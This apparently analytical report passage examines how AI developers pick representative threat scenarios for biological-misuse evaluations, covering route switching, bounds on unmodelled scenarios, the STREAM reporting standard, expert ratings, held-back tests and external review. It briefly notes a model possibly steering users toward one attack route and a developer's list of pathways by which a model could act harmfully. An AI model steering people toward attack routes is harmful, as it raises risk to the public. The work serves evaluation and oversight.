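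To estimate a family's total harm from a representative set of scenarios, an analyst could assign every combination to the scenario it most resembles, multiply each group's attempts by its representative's success rate and harm, and add the results. This would make the assumption that each scenario represents its group explicit and easier to check. For example, if a representative has a success rate of 2% but its group's true average is 3%, and harm is the same throughout, the analyst would underestimate the group's harm by a third.

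A single scenario can also miss differences in how AI raises risk. Jackson and colleagues report uplift across types of attack in SaferAI's cyber models, but for different reasons. In some scenarios AI gave attackers new capabilities, and in others it let them make more attempts or made it easier for new attackers to start. An evaluator who studied only one scenario might have correctly predicted that risk would rise in the others but recommended the wrong safeguard for them.

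Even in this project, a panel of human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. The team also experimented with language models as substitute experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. Comparing the models' estimates with the human panel's in that one scenario provides useful evidence, but it does not establish whether the models would match human experts in the other eight.

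Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's steps to biology but chose scenarios by matching them to the wording of developers' thresholds. A novice using a known agent represents the lower thresholds, and an expert team with an enhanced or novel agent represents the upper ones. This makes the scenarios relevant to developers' decisions, but it leaves out state programmes, which could add to the total risk even though they fall outside the thresholds.

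They concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a defensible number, so they did not estimate how often people would attempt an attack or how much harm would follow. Righetti also had less data than he wanted on these questions, but he gave estimates with very wide ranges. Readers can see which of his assumptions they disagree with and recalculate the result. But they may remember 1.05% and forget that the upper end of the range is about 85 times the lower end. The estimates seem more useful for comparing assumptions than for deciding whether a model falls just above or below a fixed limit.

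### When actors change routes

The calculations so far assume that people keep attempting the same scenarios in the same proportions. In a new invented example, each attempt at A, B or C has a 2% chance of success without the model. Half of all attempts are at A, 40% at B and 10% at C. The model raises the chance of success to 10% for C and doesn't change it for A or B.

| Response to the model | Attempts on A | Attempts on B | Attempts on C | Overall success | Compared with no model |
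|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.8% | 1.4 times |
| Half of the attempts on A and B move to C | 25% | 20% | 55% | 6.4% | 3.2 times |
| All attempts move to C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 5 times |

A trial of A would show no change in all three cases. A trial of C would show a fivefold increase, which matches the overall increase only if everyone switches. The model's capabilities are identical in every row, so an evaluator could not determine which row is right from any capability evaluation.

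The effect on expected harm also depends on how harmful C is. If a success in C does a fifth as much harm as one in A or B, an attempt on C with the model has the same expected harm as an attempt on A or B (10% × 0.2 = 2% × 1). Switching to C would then produce more successful attacks without increasing expected harm.

People can also switch methods within a scenario. Anterola and colleagues point out that an actor may have several methods for completing a single stage, so the actor's chance of success is at least as high as the best method's. If the actor can try three independent methods, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³). Testing only one method would greatly underestimate the actor's chance of completing the stage.

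One could reasonably reply that real attackers don't compare every option and pick the best. They often keep to familiar methods, and they may not know where a model would help them most. If so, the first row of the table is the most realistic, and an evaluator can largely ignore switching.

Righetti's report cites other researchers' work that gives some historical support for this view. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots. Al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of the plan for the 11 September 2001 attacks because of its scale and complexity. COVID-19 showed how much damage a pandemic can do, yet it doesn't appear to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of al-Qaeda or ISIS.

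Other cases are evidence against it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed several times to produce biological weapons, then made a chemical weapon instead. Al-Qaeda eventually carried out the September 2001 plan, although nobody had done anything like it before. Terrorists' preferred weapons also change over time, and some research suggests that media coverage of public shootings inspires imitators. Righetti estimates that only about 16% of people who spend a month on a biological plot would continue for six months, plausibly because easier methods of attack exist.

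These cases suggest that attackers do switch, but more readily to something easier than to something difficult and new. A model could make a difficult route look easier, and an attacker might discover this by asking it for advice. It could also steer its users towards one route, as may have happened in Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5. But the historical cases don't justify choosing one row of the table, because they are few, none involves AI, and public records leave out many plots that failed early. An evaluator should therefore report the results for both no switching and complete switching, which here would give a range of 1.4 to 5 times.

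Jackson and colleagues make the related criticism that most current risk models describe one likely attack against a fixed defence. Analysts could model how attackers and defenders adapt, but this would add quantities that nobody knows how to estimate well. Otherwise they would have to update the scenarios frequently, and workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to do so.

### Bounds on scenarios nobody has modelled

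However carefully analysts choose their scenarios, they will leave some out. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk. They consider a lower bound adequate for comparing safeguards, but say that setting thresholds or giving assurances of safety requires an upper bound or a worst case.

The total harm in the modelled scenarios is a lower bound on the family's total harm because no scenario can contribute less than zero. However, the harm the AI model adds in those scenarios can exceed the harm it adds across the family. In the route-switching example, suppose the analyst has modelled only C and every attempt moves there. For every 100 attempts, successes in C rise from 0.2 to 10, an increase of 9.8. Successes across the family rise only from 2 to 10, an increase of 8, because A and B no longer have any.

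An upper bound requires limits on what the missing scenarios could add. If people make at most N attempts a year outside the modelled scenarios, each with at most a chance P of success and at most harm H, the missing scenarios add at most N × P × H to the expected harm. In the first example, the modelled scenarios had a total expected harm of 16 with the model. If there are at most 5 other attempts a year, each with at most a 10% chance of success and harm of at most 100, they add at most 50, so the family's total lies between 16 and 66.

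An evaluator can narrow this range by dividing the missing scenarios into groups. If at most 0.5 of those 5 attempts a year could cause harm above 10, the limit becomes 5 for the more harmful group (0.5 × 10% × 100) and 4.5 for the others (4.5 × 10% × 10). The family's total then lies between 16 and 25.5. The evaluator has to justify the division without detailed models of either group, but arguing that a kind of attack couldn't cause mass casualties is much easier than estimating its exact risk.

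Each limit needs its own evidence. A test of a shared bottleneck can support a limit on the chance of success, but only for routes known to require that step. For the number of attempts, an evaluator could ask independent red-teamers to propose scenarios and count how many kinds come up only once. If 12 of 200 proposals are the only ones of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate suggests that about 6% of further proposals (12/200) would be of a kind nobody had mentioned. This estimate applies only to red-teamers' proposals, which may differ from what attackers would think of.

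Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years places an upper bound on the risk. Calculating this bound doesn't require a list of scenarios. If a kind of event hasn't happened in n years and its yearly rate is constant, that rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Fifty years without a deliberately caused epidemic would therefore suggest a rate below 6% a year across all routes, including those nobody has thought of.

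But 6% is 40 times Righetti's baseline estimate of 0.15%, and supporting a limit of 0.15% would take about 2,000 years without such an epidemic. The historical record also predates today's models. If a model made success five times as likely on every route, the limit would rise to 30%. An evaluator who hasn't studied the missing scenarios can't rule out a larger factor.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and having more confidence in results on which the models agree. This helps with errors in the estimates, but models that all omit the same scenario can agree closely and still produce estimates that are far too low. An evaluator should therefore publish the modelled total and the allowance for missing scenarios as separate figures, 16 and 9.5 in the example, so that readers can replace the allowance if they don't accept the limits used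 to calculate it.

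## How claims of representativeness are reported and checked

Outsiders can question a developer's choice of scenario only if they know what the developer tested and why. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Three of its 28 criteria concern how a test relates to a threat. For each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirements and a full point for also meeting some further ones.

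### The three threat-relevance criteria

Under the criterion on threat models, a developer should say which capability a test measures and which threat model it informs, including the type of actor, the means of misuse and the AI capabilities of concern. To earn the full point, the developer must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and mention any major limits on its relevance.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented developer that worries about novices with roughly $15,000. The developer uses troubleshooting questions about virology experiments as its test because its expert consultants often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step. It admits that the questions don't specifically include agents that people have used as weapons, but adds, "we think it is still informative". This is a claim of representativeness, but the developer gives no evidence that results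 carry over to those agents. Disclosing the gap is still useful because readers can then ask for that evidence.

The criterion on scores covers how strongly a result could show that a capability is absent or present. To earn the full point, the developer has to give the score ranges, justify them and say whether it set them before running the test. The 60% threshold mentioned earlier is the one this hypothetical developer registers in advance for ruling out expert-level troubleshooting ability. It chose 60% because people with an undergraduate science background score that much, and because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score above 60% would call for more testing.

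The invented developer also warns that about 30% of its questions concern techniques that most misuse cases probably wouldn't require. These questions could pull a model's score below the 60% threshold even if it does well on the relevant ones. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and a model answers 49 of the 70 relevant ones correctly and 10 of the other 30. Its overall score is 59%, low enough to rule out the capability, although it scored 70% on the relevant questions. Reporting separate scores for the two groups would show this difference.

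The criterion on examples requires at least one test question and answer, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. To earn the full point, the developer must also say whether the question is typical in difficulty and relevance. The invented developer places its example at the 54th percentile for difficulty. This gives readers a good idea of an average question, but one question can't show how much the others vary or whether the test as a whole is typical of what other scenarios require.

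STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can earn full marks if the developer discloses enough for readers to recognise the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. None of the three criteria requires a developer to list the scenarios it didn't test. Version 1 also doesn't cover red teaming or uplift trials, although it includes some preliminary guidance on uplift trials. The lack of full coverage for uplift trials is a considerable gap because they are the tests for which developers most need one scenario to represent many.

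### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used version 1 of STREAM to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives to each other, which leaves 23. Of these, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven.

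Individual tests were documented less fully than that total suggests. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, and the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

None of the reports included an example question. This matters most for private tests, such as the 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge that Anthropic used for Opus 4. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether those questions require a model to recall facts or to reason and plan. Without knowing this, outsiders can't work out which other scenarios the score is relevant to.

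The o3 report shows how changing a test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question has one correct choice, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. To limit errors, two of them graded most tests independently, all three discussed the disagreements, and they invited the companies to respond. Their results cover three fairly detailed reports from early 2025 and may not apply to reports from 2026. They think reporting has become more detailed over time.

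### Asking experts to judge coverage

Even with a complete report, readers must judge how much of the other scenarios a test covers. A developer could ask experts to rate this coverage. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure for such ratings, the content validity ratio. Each expert says whether an item is essential. If n of N experts say it is, the ratio is (n − N/2)/(N/2), which runs from −1 if none do to 1 if all do. If 8 of 10 do, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5, or 0.6.

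The experts would have to rate each capability separately for each threat scenario. In an invented example, 9 of 10 experts call capability 3 essential in scenario A, and 1 of 10 calls it essential in scenario C. The ratios are 0.8 and −0.8, so a test of capability 3 is highly relevant to A and largely irrelevant to C. A single rating for "biological misuse" would hide this difference. Such ratings are feasible, since the experts who worked with Ackerman and colleagues on their bacterial framework labelled each task as essential or merely helpful.

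Some agreement would happen by chance. If ten experts answered by tossing coins, at least eight would call an item essential about 5% of the time, so about six of the 117 tasks in that framework would reach a ratio of 0.6.

More seriously, experts rate only what is on the list. If a test covers four capabilities and every expert calls all four essential, its ratios are perfect even if the scenario also requires a fifth that nobody listed. An evaluator can also raise the average by removing items that experts disagree about. Suppose six capabilities have ratios of 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0 and −0.2. Removing the last two raises the average from 0.53 to 0.85, but the test then covers less, and only a few specialists may understand why the removed capabilities matter. Experts should therefore write down what a scenario requires before they see the test.

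Like a coverage figure, the ratio leaves out how capabilities combine, what level each must reach and whether an actor could get around one of them. Experts with similar training may overlook the same things, so ten virologists could agree completely and still misjudge the operational side of an attack.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a check that depends less on ratings. It planned to map specific threat models onto its taxonomy of evaluation methods and domains to find gaps. For example, a developer that had tested only written knowledge would see that it had no evidence about automated laboratory processes. But two scenarios can fall under the same method and domain and still require different skills, so running evaluations for every combination wouldn't show that one scenario represents another.

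### Predicting the result of a held-back scenario

Expert ratings are opinions about whether results should carry over. A stronger check is to predict the result for a scenario that played no part in designing the tests, and then run it. An evaluator could do this in four steps:

1. One team defines the scenario family and tests scenarios A and B.
2. A separate team chooses scenario C from the same family and keeps it secret while the first team works.
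3. The first team receives a description of C and registers a prediction of the uplift, with a range.
4. The separate team tests C and publishes the result next to the prediction.

The prediction should be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that the uplift in C will equal the average of A and B. Suppose the uplift is 10 points in A and 20 in B, so the rule predicts 15 for C. The first team predicts 6 because it sees that C depends on a capability neither test covered. If the result is 5, the team's analysis was useful. If the result is 14, the simple rule was more accurate.

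One success wouldn't prove much, because even a team whose predicted ranges contain the true result only half the time would have a 50% chance of it. That team's chance of succeeding five times in a row would be only about 3%. The ranges also have to be narrow, since a range of 0 to 60 points would hardly ever miss the true result.

The trial of C also has to be large enough to test the prediction. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 28 people measures uplift only to within about 15 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the team's prediction of 6 from the simple rule's 15. A trial with 100 people would narrow the margin to about 8 points.

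No developer or institute appears to have published such a test for whole biological threat scenarios. The closest practice is at SecureBio, which keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. A mismatch could reveal that the other tasks had leaked or that a developer had optimised for them. If the scores match, the result probably holds for other tasks of the same kind, but this doesn't show that it holds for a scenario with a different actor or agent.

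*Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the report that Anthropic published in August 2026, raises a related objection. Anthropic's report lists eight pathways by which a model could itself act harmfully and argues that each is under control. thezvi thinks such a list provides much assurance only if it works like a held-out test set, which the developer didn't have in mind when it prepared its defences. Otherwise, success on the eight pathways is a poor guide to how the defences would handle an unexpected one. The same reasoning applies to a biological test that a developer has refined around one scenario for several generations of models.

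Evaluators could start with inexpensive automated tests on harmless tasks, each time holding back a different task and trying to predict its result from the others. This would show whether they can predict how results carry over between computer tasks, before committing hundreds of expert hours to a held-back uplift trial.

### Rules on scenarios and outside testing

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, addresses scenarios more directly than STREAM does. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to developing appropriate scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and they must consider chemical and biological risk. The commitment covers the number of scenarios and their level of detail, but the code sets no minimum number.

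Signatories also commit to evaluations with external validity, meaning that the results should be a reasonable proxy for the model's behavior outside the test environment. On a narrow reading, a developer could meet this commitment by showing that a result for scenario A holds when real people attempt A. On a broader reading, a developer that applies the result to a whole family would also have to show that it holds for the other scenarios in the family, B and C. The broader reading makes more sense if the developer relies on one trial to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

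The code also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and for a report to the EU's AI Office. The office can therefore ask about scenarios that a developer doesn't describe in public.

In the United States, outside testing depends more on what each company allows. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on what auditors find. Control over scope is particularly important for representativeness because an outside evaluator who repeats the developer's test of A can confirm the score but can't discover that C would have given a different result. SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or deploys, and to offer liability protection to developers that submit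 their models for testing and address the risks found.

In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose the results. Such a law would do more to settle whether a scenario is representative if it let the evaluators choose some of the scenarios.

### What outside reviewers have found

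In the September 2026 outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons but thought it relied too heavily on subjective work by a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. They recommended using more experts and developing new automated tests aimed at the bottlenecks to catastrophic harm. More experts would make the ratings more reliable, but only new tests or scenarios would extend Anthropic's evaluation to more of the scenario family.

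The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check of its chemical and biological conclusions. For other risks, including those from autonomous behaviour, it had given outside organisations a version similar to the final model. The reviewers had only public evidence, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not the plans, transcripts or rubrics it relied on. They suggested that an assessor should be able to see all the non-public data and ask follow-up questions, and cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of how this could work.

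A developer can share confidential evidence with a reviewer who then disagrees in public, as a case outside biology shows. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and Anthropic gave the reviewers non-public material. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published this criticism with an appendix on how it conducted the review.

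Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers biological weapons among other risks, has had less outside checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can now demand an external review of these reports but had not done so. thezvi thinks the Trust should at least demand one next time. He also accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario for the revised novel-weapons threshold, but not as the only one.

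### Secrecy and attestation

Developers have good reasons to withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil a test. But withholding them also protects a poor choice of scenario from criticism, and readers can't tell which purpose it serves.

Much of what readers need to check a claim of representativeness isn't sensitive. A developer could label its scenarios A to E and publish how many it considered, how it chose the one it tested, and how much of each of the others that test covers. A reader told that the test of A covers 25% of C, weighted by difficulty, still wouldn't know what C involves. Describing the other 75% would require more care, because the description could point attackers towards a route nobody has tested. Reed and colleagues also argue that publishing a single example question, with the most sensitive parts removed, carries little risk.

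A full redaction is sometimes unnecessary even when the details are sensitive. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review a draft of the August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, one criticism in the review was that Anthropic had removed an entire incident concerning model alignment when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer, but publishing an abstract version would also work for many threat scenarios.

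STREAM allows attestation for details that have to stay secret. A developer keeps full credit if it gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. How useful the statement is depends on what it covers, as two invented examples show. "We received the full scenario" would confirm only that the scenario exists. A reviewer could instead write, "We chose scenarios B to E ourselves and compared them with A. The test of A covers the hardest requirements of B but not those of C, D or E." This would give readers a reason to limit the conclusion to A and B without revealing anything about the scenarios.

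SecureBio's rules for its own assessments would make such statements more credible. It controls the methods and analysis and accepts no funding that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't use redactions to hide poor results. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Reviewers may still hesitate to criticise a company that controls their access to future models, which is a reason for a government or another outside body to choose the reviewer.

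An attestation also can't cover what the developer has overlooked. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not cover the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. The company later found that its biological safeguards had not been running on those platforms for about eleven months. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. A reviewer who only checked the report against its supporting evidence could easily have missed this. A reviewer who checks only the scenarios on a developer's private list could miss a threat in the same way, so reviewers should draw up their own list before seeing the developer's.
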